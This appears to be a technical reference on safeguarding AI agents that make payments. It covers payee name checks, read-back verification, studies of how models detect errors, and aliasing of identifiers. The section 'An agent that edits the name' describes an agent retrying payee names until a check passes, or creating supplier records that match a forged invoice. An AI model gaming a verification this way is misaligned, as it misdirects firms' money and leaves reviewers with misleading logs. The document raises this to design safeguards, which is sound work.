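In the EU, the payer's bank isn't liable for a payment to the wrong IBAN if it made the check and passed on the required warning before the payer went ahead. If it skips the check or fails to warn the payer, and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payer. The Euro Banking Association says the payee's bank is responsible for the answer it gives, so that bank may have to cover the loss if it wrongly reports a match.

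*Banks’ instant payment services largely well implemented*, a review of nine banks by the Finnish financial supervisor (FIN-FSA), found that some didn't fully meet the rules on communicating with customers. FIN-FSA told banks to warn customers clearly that accepting a mismatch could send the money to the wrong recipient, and to explain how accepting affects the bank's liability. If an agent dismisses that warning, the bank will probably treat the firm as having accepted the mismatch.

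Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse individuals, small charities and very small businesses that a fraudster tricks into sending a payment. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, according to obconnect's *APP Fraud Reimbursement*, a guide from a company that sells name checks. The firm in the earlier example would probably be too large to qualify, because it would pay suppliers about £4.8 million a year if all 2,600 of its annual payments were the size of the example invoice. The scheme also doesn't cover a payer's own mistakes, including a swap by the payer's agent.

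The EU is preparing a similar change. PwC Legal (2026) describes a planned right to a refund for victims of impersonation fraud, along with stricter liability for payment providers. A firm whose agent chose the wrong supplier would have no impersonation on which to base a refund claim.

### How often do the names match?

Cazenave and Hollette report these results from France for December 2025 and January 2026:

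- **Match:** 66%
- **Close match:** 13%
- **No match:** 19%
- **No answer:** 2%

Most of the "no match" answers were probably false alarms caused by differences in how people and banks write names. If many had been real mistakes, a large share of French transfers would have been going to the wrong people for years. The results come mainly from individuals making single payments, because many companies had not yet started using the check for their payment files.

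Match rates differ between systems. LUXHUB, which runs a platform in Luxembourg, reports that full and close matches have together exceeded 90% since December 2025. It attributes this to better customer data and adjustments to the matching rules. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a better check, since a program that answered "match" to everything would score 100%. Judging the matching rules also requires knowing how many wrong accounts they let through.

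The number of false alarms determines what a warning is worth. Let *π* be the share of payments that would go to the wrong holder, and *f* the share of correct payments that get "no match". If every wrong payment also gets "no match", the share of warnings that are real is

*π* / (*π* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments and sends five to suppliers whose names differ from the intended payee's. At the French rate of 19%, the check would raise about 194 warnings, of which five, or about one in 39, would be real. A reviewer could easily get used to approving the flagged payments. If the firm corrected the names in its supplier file and the rate fell to 2%, the check would raise about 25 warnings, and one in five would be real.

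A firm can reduce *f* by storing the results of its checks, because it pays the same suppliers repeatedly. With 200 suppliers and the French rates, it would have to sort out about 38 "no match" answers and 26 close matches once. If it never stored the results, the same rates would produce about 490 "no match" answers and 340 close matches a year. Cazenave and Hollette note that the regulation doesn't require banks to check a whole supplier file outside the payment process, so firms may have to clean up their records one payment at a time or buy a separate service.

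### Fewer mistakes, but how much less fraud?

According to the Romanian payments site nocash.ro (2026), the check is meant to prevent accidental transfers caused by typing errors and to combat fraud in which the victim is tricked into sending money. Someone who mistypes a digit has no reason to ignore a warning, but a fraud victim may be on the phone with the fraudster, who is ready to explain it away.

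Some of the evidence that the check prevents mistakes comes from users. In a February 2026 survey described in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the name check. Half of those, about a third of the population, said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers. Some of them may have counted a false alarm as a mistake prevented. The survey also doesn't show how many wrong transfers still went through.

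RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* reports that the check cut misdirected payments in the Netherlands by 67% and fraud of all kinds by 81%. The article relays the arguments of Tietoevry Banking, a software supplier that stands to gain if banks adopt the check. The fall in misdirected payments is plausible, but the fall in fraud is harder to attribute to the check alone, because a name check can't stop a victim from paying an account in the name the fraudster gave. Banks also introduce other defences over time, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from the check's.

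In France, by contrast, fraud by transfer rose by €130 million in 2025 to about €485 million, according to OSMP. Fraud that works by manipulating the victim rose by 34% to €516 million, of which €376 million went by transfer, according to the Banque de France (2026). The check was in force for only the last 12 weeks of the year, so we can't tell from these totals whether it worked. The most common manipulation was a call from someone posing as the victim's bank adviser, who can weaken the check by telling the victim to expect a mismatch.

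The check is better suited to fraud in which the criminal keeps a real supplier's name and replaces only the account number, which is the fraud most like an agent's error. Latvijas Banka gives this as a case in which the payer can stop the payment after a warning. Fraudsters have started to adapt, though. In a note published with Cazenave and Hollette's article, the anti-fraud coordinator Chrystel-Anne Pomel describes criminals who claim that the check works better for individuals and ask the victim to pay the company's finance chief instead.

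SEPAmail.eu's *Successful launch for the DIAMOND 2 VoP service*, from the operator of a French system for these requests, reports that the check has had no effect on the number of transfers. Customers may have understood that a mismatch is often harmless, or they may have clicked through the warnings without reading them, and the number of transfers doesn't show which.

### Dutch, Australian and American arrangements

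Dutch banks began offering a name check in 2017, eight years before EU law required it. Australians have long been able to pay a phone number or email address registered as a "PayID" and see the account holder's name before they confirm. In 2025, Australian banks began to introduce their own Confirmation of Payee for payments to ordinary account numbers, which PayID doesn't cover.

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's general duty to check names. Federal Reserve Financial Services (2026) lists Payee Name Verification among its services for banks, so American banks have at least one central source for such a check.

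In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, warned that AI lets criminals impersonate people and take over accounts quickly and at scale. PYMNTS's *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (2026) says that when a supplier's account details change, a bank should check both that the name on the new account matches the intended payee and that the supplier really asked for the change. A name check can confirm the match but not that the supplier made the request. PYMNTS also reports that 43% of scam victims made or authorised a payment within an hour of first contact, which leaves little time to verify the request.

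### The invoice's four cases

In an agent's payment tool, the check works best if ordinary code supplies the name. The agent proposes an account number, the code looks up the intended payee's name in a supplier file that the agent can't change, and the bank checks whether the name matches the account. The alternative is to let the agent write both the name and the number, often from the same invoice. The table shows what happens to the four failures described at the start of this reference.

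| Failure | Name from the supplier file | Name from the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| A miscopied number reaches a stranger | No match | No match |
| The agent uses the Irish supplier's number | No match | No match, unless the agent takes the Irish supplier's name too |
| The agent invents a number | No match, or no such account | No match, or no such account |
| A fraudster forges the invoice | No match, unless the fraudster's account has the supplier's name | Match, if the invoice shows the name on the fraudster's account |

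*Results that the rules imply, assuming that the name comparison works correctly.*

When an agent miscopies or invents an account number, the source of the name hardly matters. The name check adds the most protection for British account numbers that have no check digits.

A swap is harder to catch because it can happen at two points. If the agent gives the right supplier's name but copies the account number from a neighbouring invoice, the name won't match the account holder's and the payment stops. If the agent opens the wrong supplier's record and the code takes both the name and the number from it, they will match. The payee's name therefore has to come from something settled before the agent looks up bank details, such as an approved purchase order.

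Even this doesn't help when two payees have the same name. In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, all five expected swaps were between suppliers that shared a name, so a name check would pass them all. A tax number could tell the suppliers apart. Cazenave and Hollette recommend matching companies by VAT number, which is less open to interpretation than a name. This only works if firms collect the numbers and the payee's bank announces that it can check them.

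A forged invoice passes a payee check most easily if the agent trusts everything printed on it. The fraudster could write "please pay our partner, Quayside Services Ltd" and give that company's real account number. The agent would copy both correctly, and the bank would correctly report a match. Pomel's example of a request to pay the finance chief works the same way.

If the name comes from the supplier file instead, the fraudster needs an account that appears to belong to Harbour Print. This is harder, but a fraudster could register a company with a similar name and hope for a close match. A French register of accounts reported for suspected fraud, opened in May 2026, can help because it flags the account regardless of the holder's name. OSMP also advises payers to call the payee when in doubt, particularly after a recent change of bank details. The phone number must come from the firm's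 own records, since a forged invoice may list the fraudster's number.

The supplier file is a useful check on the agent only if the agent can't edit it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that an AI's authority is a bigger financial risk than its tendency to make things up, and gives the example of an AI that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. Such an agent could read a forged invoice, add the fraudster as a supplier, and then find that the invoice perfectly matches the record it just created.

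### Who may accept a close match?

When the check finds a close match, it also returns the name on the account, so someone has to decide whether the difference matters. Many differences are trivial. If the supplier file has "Harbour Print Ltd." and the bank has "Harbour Print Ltd", code can ignore the full stop.

Differences in legal form need more care. Under PKO Bank Polski's rules, it would be a close match if a payment meant for Harbour Print GmbH went to Harbour Print sp. z o.o. These could be two branches of a family business with separate accounts, and an agent that had confused their invoices would see only a small difference at the end of the name. A fraudster could also set up the second company to exploit the similarity.

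An agent is poorly placed to make this decision because the error may be its own. It has already treated the number as right, so a nearly correct name looks like confirmation. Agents in the experiment that Wang and colleagues cite had similar trouble with believable wrong values.

The firm can instead write a short rule in code that automatically accepts differences in capitals, accents and punctuation and sends everything else to a person. Once that person confirms that Harbour Print sp. z o.o. is the right company, the firm can store the full name with the account number. Later payments should then match exactly, so a new close match for the same supplier is a reason to check again.

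### An agent that edits the name

After a close match, an agent could paste the bank's version of the name into the payment and repeat the check. This would return a full match but provide no new evidence, because the bank would be comparing its own record with itself. If the log kept only the last attempt, a reviewer would see an ordinary payment to a verified payee.

A "no match" answer doesn't reveal the account holder's name, but an agent with access to the supplier file can guess it. Suppose the payment to Harbour Print contains the Irish supplier's IBAN. The agent could drop "Ltd", try a shorter form of the name, and then try other suppliers' names until the Irish firm's name matched. That match would be good evidence of a swap. But an agent trying only to get the payment accepted would send the money to the wrong firm with the bank's approval. The paying firm would have no claim against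 the bank, because the bank had answered correctly about the name it received.

Changing the payee's name until it matches is like changing an IBAN's digits until they pass. How often agents would do this is unknown, but the tool can make it impossible. Its code sends the name from the supplier file, so the agent never writes it, and checks each proposed account number only once. If the names differ, the payment is held until a person reviews it. The log should keep every check result, including those from before any correction.

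As with check digits, the tool also has to send exactly the account number that passed the check.

### Payment files and missing answers

Firms often send their bank hundreds of payments in one file, and the check is weakest for these payments. Siebrecht notes that the regulation lets payers who aren't consumers opt out of the check for payments sent as a package, and opt back in later. Cazenave and Hollette found that most of their corporate clients were still observing and assessing the check for payment files.

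Some payments also go ahead automatically even when the check hasn't confirmed the payee. Under the rules in *Verification of Payee (VoP)*, from the international payments company Convera, payments in euro files from 15 June 2026 go ahead automatically after a match, after a close match, and when verification isn't possible. At the French rates, 15% of payments would go ahead without a full match. This may be convenient for someone who fixes a few typing errors in a file, but if an agent swaps two similarly named companies, or makes any error that coincides with an outage, the payment still goes through.

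According to FIN-FSA, several of the nine Finnish banks had general disruptions to the service in its early phase, as well as trouble matching names reliably. SEPAmail.eu reports that 82% of requests succeeded on the first day and that the rate later rose to 98%. If "success" means that the request got an answer, nearly one in five went unanswered on the first day.

A payment tool must therefore have a rule for when the payee check returns no answer. If the tool treats no answer as permission, payments go through unchecked whenever the service is down, and the agent has no reason to mention it. If the tool holds the payment instead, the firm with 2,600 payments a year would have to retry or review only about one a week, at the French rate of 2%.

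Some payments can't be checked. OSMP says the service may not be available for international or foreign-currency transfers. The European Payments Council is considering extending the EU check to countries that use euro transfers but are outside the European Economic Area, including Britain. It planned to publish the new rules in November 2026 and bring them into force a year later. Until then, a firm in Dublin that pays Harbour Print's British IBAN in euros can't count on the EU check and has to confirm the account another way.

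The next version may also give more detailed codes for "not applicable". At present, a tool may not be able to tell a temporary fault from an account that the scheme can never check. With better codes, it could retry after a fault and, if the account can't be checked, refer the payment straight to a person for review.

### What agent payment pilots check

Banks and payment companies have so far concentrated instead on whether an agent has permission to act. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. By October, large American banks were detecting unauthorised agents in customer accounts and removing them, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026).

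*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two new pilots that try to give legitimate agents a way to identify themselves. In one, from Visa, BILL and Billtrust, an agent starts payment of an approved invoice. Billtrust uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent, and BILL completes the payment. In the other, Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan Payments, let an agent from the South Korean company Hyundai Card manage a euro account. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared each request with a digitally signed mandate. It could then carry out the trade, pass it to a person or refuse it.

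Neither description mentions comparing the payee's name with the account holder's. The companies may do this elsewhere in the process, and the EU's name check applies anyway if an agent's payment goes out as an ordinary euro transfer. But the controls Daly describes check which agent is acting and what it is allowed to do. An authorised agent that confuses two approved suppliers would pass both checks.

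A mandate could catch more errors if it named the payee. It could list Harbour Print with its account number, and code would then refuse any other number for that supplier. A list of approved accounts without names would be weaker, because code would also accept the Irish supplier's account for a payment to Harbour Print.

European regulators may limit agents' ability to make payments without a person's approval. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Banque de France, said in April 2026 that agent payments would have to fit the EU's rules on strong authentication, under which a customer typically confirms a payment with a phone and a fingerprint or code. He mentioned the name check separately, as a tool for making instant transfers safer (Beau, 2026). If a person has to confirm each payment, the confirmation screen should show the name check's result and the supplier's name from the firm's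 own file.

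## Does reading the value back catch the error?

In a read-back, the person who receives a message repeats it so that the sender can compare it with what they meant. Pilots, nurses and laboratory staff have long used this method for numbers they must get right, and several studies have measured how well it works. Software can use it too, but only if it compares the repeated value with the original, because an agent that has copied a number wrong can simply repeat the wrong number.

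### Pilots and air traffic controllers

When an aircraft leaves one controller's area, the controller tells the pilot which radio frequency to use next. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the controller says "Aircraft 123, contact Kansas City Center on 125.46", and the pilot answers "twenty-five forty-six, Aircraft 123". (Pilots can drop the leading 1 because all these frequencies begin with it.) The controller compares the answer with the intended frequency and should correct an error such as "twenty-five sixty-four".

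The loop fails only if the pilot reads back a wrong value and the controller doesn't notice. Lennertz and colleagues counted both kinds of error in ten hours of recordings from 2016. Pilots read back nine of 1,169 instructions wrongly (0.77%), and controllers corrected seven of the nine, which left about one uncorrected error per 585 instructions. That last figure is uncertain because it rests on only nine wrong read-backs, and the share that controllers miss could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%. An earlier study of similar traffic found almost the same rate of wrong read-backs, 0.76%, with 11% of them uncorrected. An analysis of control tower communications for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, found errors in under 1% of 8,444 messages.

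*The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) reports a higher rate. In 51 hours of recordings, 151 of 3,799 read-backs (4.0%) changed or reordered part of the instruction, such as "two four zero" for "two three zero". This strict definition counted slang, such as "nineteen zip" for 119.0, as an error. Controllers also sometimes miss most errors. At approach and departure control, they have let more than nine in ten faulty read-backs pass, under a broad definition that includes missing words and digits.

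Errors were more common when one message contained several instructions. Prinzo and colleagues recommend giving at most three instructions per message and spelling out the names of places on the route, as in "C-O-B-A-D".

Pilots also ask when they are unsure. In the Kansas City recordings, they asked controllers 28 times to repeat something, three times as often as they read something back wrongly. An agent that can't make out a digit on a scanned invoice should likewise ask instead of guessing.

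A pilot sometimes accepts a frequency meant for another aircraft, and including the call sign in the read-back guards against this. Similarly, a payment read-back needs the payee's name next to the account number to guard against using another payee's number.

### Telephoned results and spoken orders

Hospital laboratories telephone urgent results to doctors and nurses. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, had recipients at three health care organisations repeat each result. In 822 calls, this caught 29 errors (3.5%). The read-back took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error caught. The count doesn't include errors that the callers failed to notice.

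Errors in spoken drug orders also fell at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. According to the press release *Verbal Medical Order Errors Reduced to Zero*, researchers found errors in 9.1% of 70 orders that a junior doctor had entered into the computer during ward rounds, including two orders for the wrong drug. After the hospital required the junior doctor to read each entry aloud for a senior doctor to confirm, they found no errors in 75 orders. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 4%. This was also a before-and-after comparison, so staff may have taken more care because they knew about the problem.

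*Ensuring Accurate, Timely Medication Orders and Reducing Errors* (Mailman, Betcher and Semchuk, 2017) compared intensive care rounds with and without read-back over the same period. For read-back, one doctor wrote the orders and a nurse read them aloud to the team. At least one order needed correcting after 11 of 52 rounds with read-back (21%) and 55 of 72 without (76%). The senior doctor chose when to use read-back, so part of the difference may be due to differences between doctors or days.

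Read-back took 34 seconds per patient, or about four minutes for a round of seven patients. The median time a pharmacist spent correcting orders afterwards fell from 8.6 minutes to 1.1.

Read-back can miss an error when two numbers sound alike. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a telephone order for 15 mg of Toradol, a painkiller, that someone heard as 50 mg. The patient received the drug before a pharmacist had reviewed the order. If the listener had read back "fifty", the prescriber could have heard "fifteen". NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions* therefore advises saying the dose as "fifty milligrams" and then as "five zero milligrams".

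People also skip the procedure, whereas software can at least perform it every time. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, trauma teams closed the loop for 111 of 151 spoken drug orders (73.5%). *Critical values notification*, a 2015 survey of Nigerian laboratories, found a read-back policy at only nine of the 38 that telephoned urgent results.

### What the comparison needs

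A controller can correct a pilot's read-back because the controller knows which frequency was meant. If the controller gives the wrong frequency, an accurate read-back sounds right to both of them. Lennertz and colleagues cite an analysis of lost radio contact around Kansas City in which 14% of cases came from controllers giving the wrong frequency. An agent has the same problem with a forged invoice, because reading the payment details back accurately doesn't reveal that the invoice itself is wrong.

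The value read back must also be the one that will take effect. According to NursingCenter, American accreditation rules require a nurse who takes a spoken order to write it down and then read it back, not just repeat it. A nurse who hears "fifteen", writes 50 and repeats "fifteen" from memory will get the prescriber's approval for a dose that isn't on the chart. The prescriber then has to confirm what the nurse reads out, and AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide to read-back from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, includes this step.

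When an agent checks its own work, there may be no independent listener, and the agent may not reread the source. Suppose the invoice lists account 98765432, but the agent has entered 98765431 in the payment. When the program prompts it for the account number, the agent replies, "98765431." When prompted to confirm that this matches the invoice, it replies, "Yes, 98765431." The wrong number now appears three times in the agent's context, but the program has no new evidence that it is right, because the agent could have copied both replies from its own tool call.

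A better check is to give the model the invoice in a new session, without the proposed payment, and ask for the account number again. Code then compares the two numbers. The model can't copy its first answer, so the comparison can reveal an error.

Agreement is weaker evidence because, as with repeated runs, the same model may make the same mistake both times. Even when the right and wrong tokens have nearly equal scores, as described in *When Copying Is Hard*, a model that always picks the higher score will usually choose the same token again if the prompt hasn't changed. If the agent opened the wrong supplier's invoice, reading it twice will give the same wrong identifier both times.

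Systematic errors are especially likely to survive a second reading. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) checked 372 values in records that a language model had drafted from published papers and found 19 wrong, all in the same field, where the software had filled in "mixed" by default. Running the same software again would probably have produced the same 19 errors.

### How well do models find errors?

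Models often miss errors in their own output that they can correct elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed models the same errors, including some in mathematics problems, either as their own work or as someone else's. It measured a "blind spot", roughly the share of errors that a model could correct in someone else's work but not in its own. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently find many of these errors but didn't look for them unprompted.

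A model's account of an error can also be wrong. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaced the word "the" in models' answers with words such as "rowboat". Qwen2.5-72B apologised as if it had made the error, while a smaller Qwen model blamed a typing mistake by the user. If a firm's harness corrupts an account number, the agent's apology doesn't show that the agent miscopied it.

A separate reviewer helps but still misses many errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of them. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That wasn't significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using a different model. Song also reports gaps in the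 records of the same-model reviews.

Long jobs can make reviewing much worse. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found half of the planted errors when it checked one document at a time, but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported errors that weren't in any document. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found only two of 39 planted errors when it compared a table of extracted data with its sources, five documents at a time. The researchers had planted wrong publication dates and moved text between rows and columns.

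Training a model to compare texts can help, but it works better for some errors than others. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes a model trained to find discrepancies between farm machinery manuals in different languages. It caught 81% to 100% of word-level errors in nearly every language, but between 47% and 92% of wrong units. A dose checker with the same weakness could miss milligrams written in place of micrograms.

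Most of these errors were harder to find than a wrong digit in one of two short strings placed side by side. A current model would probably notice that wrong digit, but ordinary code can compare the strings without error.

### Ask for the number, not for a yes

The wording of the check matters too. Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues (2025), in *Auto Review*, studied an automated system that phones American insurers and notes details such as the call's reference number. The system got 12.9% of reference numbers wrong. To check each number against a transcript of the call, the researchers either showed a language model the number and asked whether it was correct, or asked the model to find the number itself and compared the two numbers.

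| Check | Correct numbers approved (of 871) | Wrong numbers approved (of 129) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini judges the proposed number | 657 | 35 |
| Gemini finds the number, then code compares | 258 | 5 |
| Specially trained GPT-3.5 judges the proposed number | 866 | 57 |

*Expected results for 1,000 reference numbers, calculated from the rates that Qamar and colleagues report.*

When Gemini had to find the number itself, far fewer wrong numbers got through. But this check sent 613 correct numbers to a person, because Gemini often failed to extract the right number from a noisy transcript. It should agree with correct numbers more often when reading a clearly printed invoice. The trained GPT-3.5 had the best overall score in the paper, yet it approved 57 of the 129 wrong numbers. It scored well mainly because it approved almost everything, and most numbers were correct.

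Both methods relied on the same transcript. If the speech recognition software had dropped a zero from a reference number, the original system and the checker could both have copied the shorter number without changes. To catch that error, someone would have to listen to the recording or ask the insurer again.

### A read-back between machines

In a machine version of the aviation loop, the bank's system reads back what it has stored, and code plays the part of the controller:

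1. The agent proposes a payment, and the payment tool saves it with the bank as a draft.
2. The bank returns the stored account number and the holder's name, or at least the result of its name check.
3. Code finds the intended supplier on the approved purchase order and looks up that supplier's name and account number in the firm's own file.
4. Code removes the spaces, compares every character of the account number, and checks the name. If either disagrees, it holds the payment.

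This catches any miscopied or invented number, and it catches a swap if the purchase order names the right supplier. The agent takes no part in the comparison, so it can't explain away a mismatch.

The bank must return the account number it has stored, not a copy of the request. Suppose the agent correctly sends 01234567, but the bank's software saves it as a number and drops the zero, leaving 1234567. A copy of the request would still match the supplier file, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

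Aviation is making a similar change. Controllers can send some instructions as text over a data link, and on some aircraft the pilot can load them into the equipment with a button press or two. Lennertz and colleagues point out that this removes read-back and listening errors, but a controller can still send an instruction by mistake.

Checking a value against a record is reliable only if the record is complete and up to date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) compares model reviewers with a plain lookup in a record of which clauses in a document have been replaced. The lookup flags exactly the clauses that the record marks, so when the researchers deleted a quarter or half of the record's links, it could not flag the clauses affected. Likewise, if a firm's supplier file contains an old account number, code that checks payments against the file will hold a correct payment to the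 new account or approve an incorrect payment to the old one.

A new supplier has no account number on file, but code can still check whether the agent's number appears anywhere on the invoice, ignoring spaces. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* used a similar check to confirm that 386 figures appeared in the papers they came from. The check catches invented numbers and nearly all copying errors, but it misses cases where the agent mistakes one number on the page for another. A new supplier's details therefore also need to be confirmed outside the invoice, for example by calling a known phone number.

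### What can a person catch?

Many firms ask a person to approve each payment. The controller can catch a wrong read-back because they know the right frequency, but hardly anyone knows a supplier's IBAN by heart. If the approval screen shows only the agent's copy of the IBAN, the approver has nothing to compare it with.

People miss differences even when both values are available. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted errors before giving a drug. Only 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband differed from the name in the electronic record. The median participant completed one of the seven items in the double check they were supposed to do. Names are easier to read than account numbers, so approvers might do worse with a 22-character IBAN.

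Shortened identifiers make the task harder still. A wallet might display the Ethereum address 0x52908400098527886E0F7030069857D2E4169EE7 as

0x5290…9EE7

The shortened address shows eight of the 40 characters after the "0x". If an agent miscopies one random character, the error has an 80% chance of falling in the hidden part. An approver who compares the visible characters perfectly would then approve the wrong address.

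The short form works much better against accidental swaps, because two unrelated addresses almost never share the same eight characters. Fraudsters exploit people's trust in it by making an address with the same characters at each end as one the victim already uses, then trying to get the victim to copy the false one from a list of past transactions. An agent that takes an address from that list can make the same mistake, even if it copies all 40 characters correctly. The safe check is to compare the full address with an entry in an address book that neither the agent nor a stranger can change.

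Repeated requests are likely to make approvers less careful. In the Kansas City recordings, controllers heard a wrong read-back about once in 130 instructions. At an error rate of 0.1%, someone who approves 50 payments a week would see a wrong account number about once every 20 weeks, and approving without looking would be right 999 times in 1,000. If the approver compared only one number in five, they would catch about one error and miss about four every two years.

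Interruptions also affect checking. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, more nurses made errors in four simulated tasks when interrupted, including checking the volume in a syringe and programming a pump. The researchers then introduced several changes together, including a quiet booth for checking, a no-interruption zone and better order screens. Errors in the four tasks fell significantly, but errors in other checking tasks did not. We can't tell from this experiment how much the better screens contributed.

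For an account number, a good display would put the two full strings one above the other, in groups of four:

```
Supplier file   GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32
This payment    GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 82

^
```

Code that can place the marker has already found the difference, so the person doesn't need to search for it. They need to find out which number is right, for example by calling the supplier. If code released every payment that matched the supplier file, an approver who now sees 50 requests a week might see two or three, each with a stated reason to look closely.

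A firm can also check how often its approvers catch errors by occasionally adding a test payment with one wrong digit, which the system blocks whatever the approver decides. If they catch 12 out of 20, the approval step stops about 60% of such errors, though the estimate could be off by 20 percentage points or more.

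## How can a system avoid making the model copy identifiers?

The checks in the previous sections look for errors after the model has written the identifier. A developer can also design the system so that the model doesn't have to copy it. The model can instead write a short stand-in, pick the identifier from a list, or give ordinary code its location. These designs prevent most miscopies and fabrications, but when there is more than one possible record, the model can still choose the wrong one.

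### Aliases

An alias is a short stand-in that code turns back into the original identifier. Hale, in *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, describes the method in five steps:

1. Collect all the identifiers in the input.
2. Give each different identifier a number.
3. Replace the identifiers in the prompt with their numbers.
4. Run the model.
5. Replace the numbers in the reply with the original identifiers.

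An agent that pays a batch of invoices would be given "supplier 1" and "supplier 2" instead of two IBANs. To pay the British supplier, it would write "supplier 2", and code would look up GB82WEST12345698765432 and send it to the bank. The model can't miscopy the IBAN because the IBAN is never in its input.

Aliases also shorten the prompt. At Hale's count of 24 tokens per UUID, a list of 200 items shrinks by about 4,600 tokens.

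Hale, of the software company Boundary, tried the method on Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The prompt listed 200 items, each with a name and one of 100 class IDs, and the model had to group the items by class and count them.

| IDs in the prompt | Errors in run 1 | Errors in run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUIDs | 29 | 68 | 48.5 |
| Numbers from the start | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| UUIDs replaced by numbers | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

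*Errors in grouping 200 items, from Hale.*

The 48.5 errors include dropped IDs and wrong counts as well as miscopied IDs. A model that loses its place in a long list can make both of those other mistakes while spelling every ID correctly. The test was also small, its two runs with UUIDs differ by more than a factor of two, and the company that ran it sees the method as a possible feature of its own product.

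The benefit depended on the size of the task. With 100 items in 50 classes, all three versions made two to four errors. Claude Opus 4, a larger model from 2025, scored 100% with numbers and 80% with UUIDs. Newer models may benefit less.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* similarly reports, without giving figures, that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even numbers counted from zero, made Claude significantly more precise in retrieval tasks.

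### When a wrong alias is also valid

A UUID with one wrong character almost never matches a record, so the error is easy to detect. But if the aliases run from 1 to 100 and the model writes 47 instead of 41, the code replaces 47 with another supplier's account number and the payment goes to that supplier.

Aliases can therefore reduce errors overall and still misdirect more payments. For example, an agent might get 50 in 10,000 UUIDs wrong, of which 45 match nothing and five belong to other suppliers. With numbered aliases, it might make only eight errors, but all eight would be valid aliases for other suppliers, so misdirected payments would rise from five to eight.

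The format of the alias affects this risk. Dexter's engineers, who use a model to sort invoice items into spending categories, found that it more easily confused numbered aliases with amounts and quantities. They switched to random strings of six letters and digits, such as a7x2k9. About 2.2 billion such strings exist, so a one-character error will almost never produce another alias from the same prompt, though the model can still mix up two whole aliases.

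A typed alias includes the kind of record it stands for, as in "supplier-7" and "invoice-7". If the model writes "invoice-7" where the payment tool requires a supplier, code can reject the call. If the alias were just "7", the tool would pay supplier 7.

Word-based aliases such as "harbour-print" are easier for the model to connect with the right firm, and a person reading the log can spot a wrong choice. They help least when two suppliers have nearly the same name, because "harbour-print" and "harbour-print-2" are easy to confuse. Adding the supplier's town would make them easier to tell apart. Numbered aliases could carry a check digit, so that every one-digit error fails the check. Neither Hale nor Dexter compares error rates for these formats.

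An alias must also keep its meaning for as long as it remains in the model's context. Dexter creates a new set of aliases for every request to the model, which works when each request stands alone. But an agent that works over many steps still has its earlier messages in context. If code renumbers the suppliers halfway through, "supplier 2" refers to different firms in the old and new messages.

Agents that keep notes can create extra copies of identifiers. The agent in *CarryOn* (2026) rewrites a short memory note at every step, and its instructions forbid copying passwords, long IDs or lists into the note. The exact values stay in the stored record of earlier steps, so the agent can copy them from there instead of from the note.

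### Choosing from a list of valid values

In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model blocks every token that would break a rule, and the model chooses among the rest. The rule might require valid JSON or limit an argument to a fixed list of values.

Take a list of three IBANs, with one token per character:

- GB82WEST12345698765432
- GB96WEST12345698761203
- IE64IRCE92050112345678

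The first character must be G or I. If the model writes G, the next must be B, and then it can choose 8 or 9. After that, only one character is allowed at each step, so the model makes at most two choices in 22 characters. It can't invent an IBAN, and it can't switch from one British supplier's number to the other's after "9876", as an unconstrained model might.

A mistake in either choice produces a complete, valid IBAN that belongs to the wrong supplier. To choose between the two British firms, the model must also pick an 8 or a 9, and neither digit is related to the firms' names. It is probably safer to let the model choose from a list of names or word-based aliases and have code look up the number.

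Chethan (2026), in *Template-as-Ontology*, argues that a list of this kind makes invented identifiers impossible for any model, not just the one in the manufacturing experiment. This is true as long as software enforces the list, but the model can still pick the wrong entry. The list must also be up to date. Chethan's system builds it from the same file that defines the factory, so adding a station to that file also adds it to the list.

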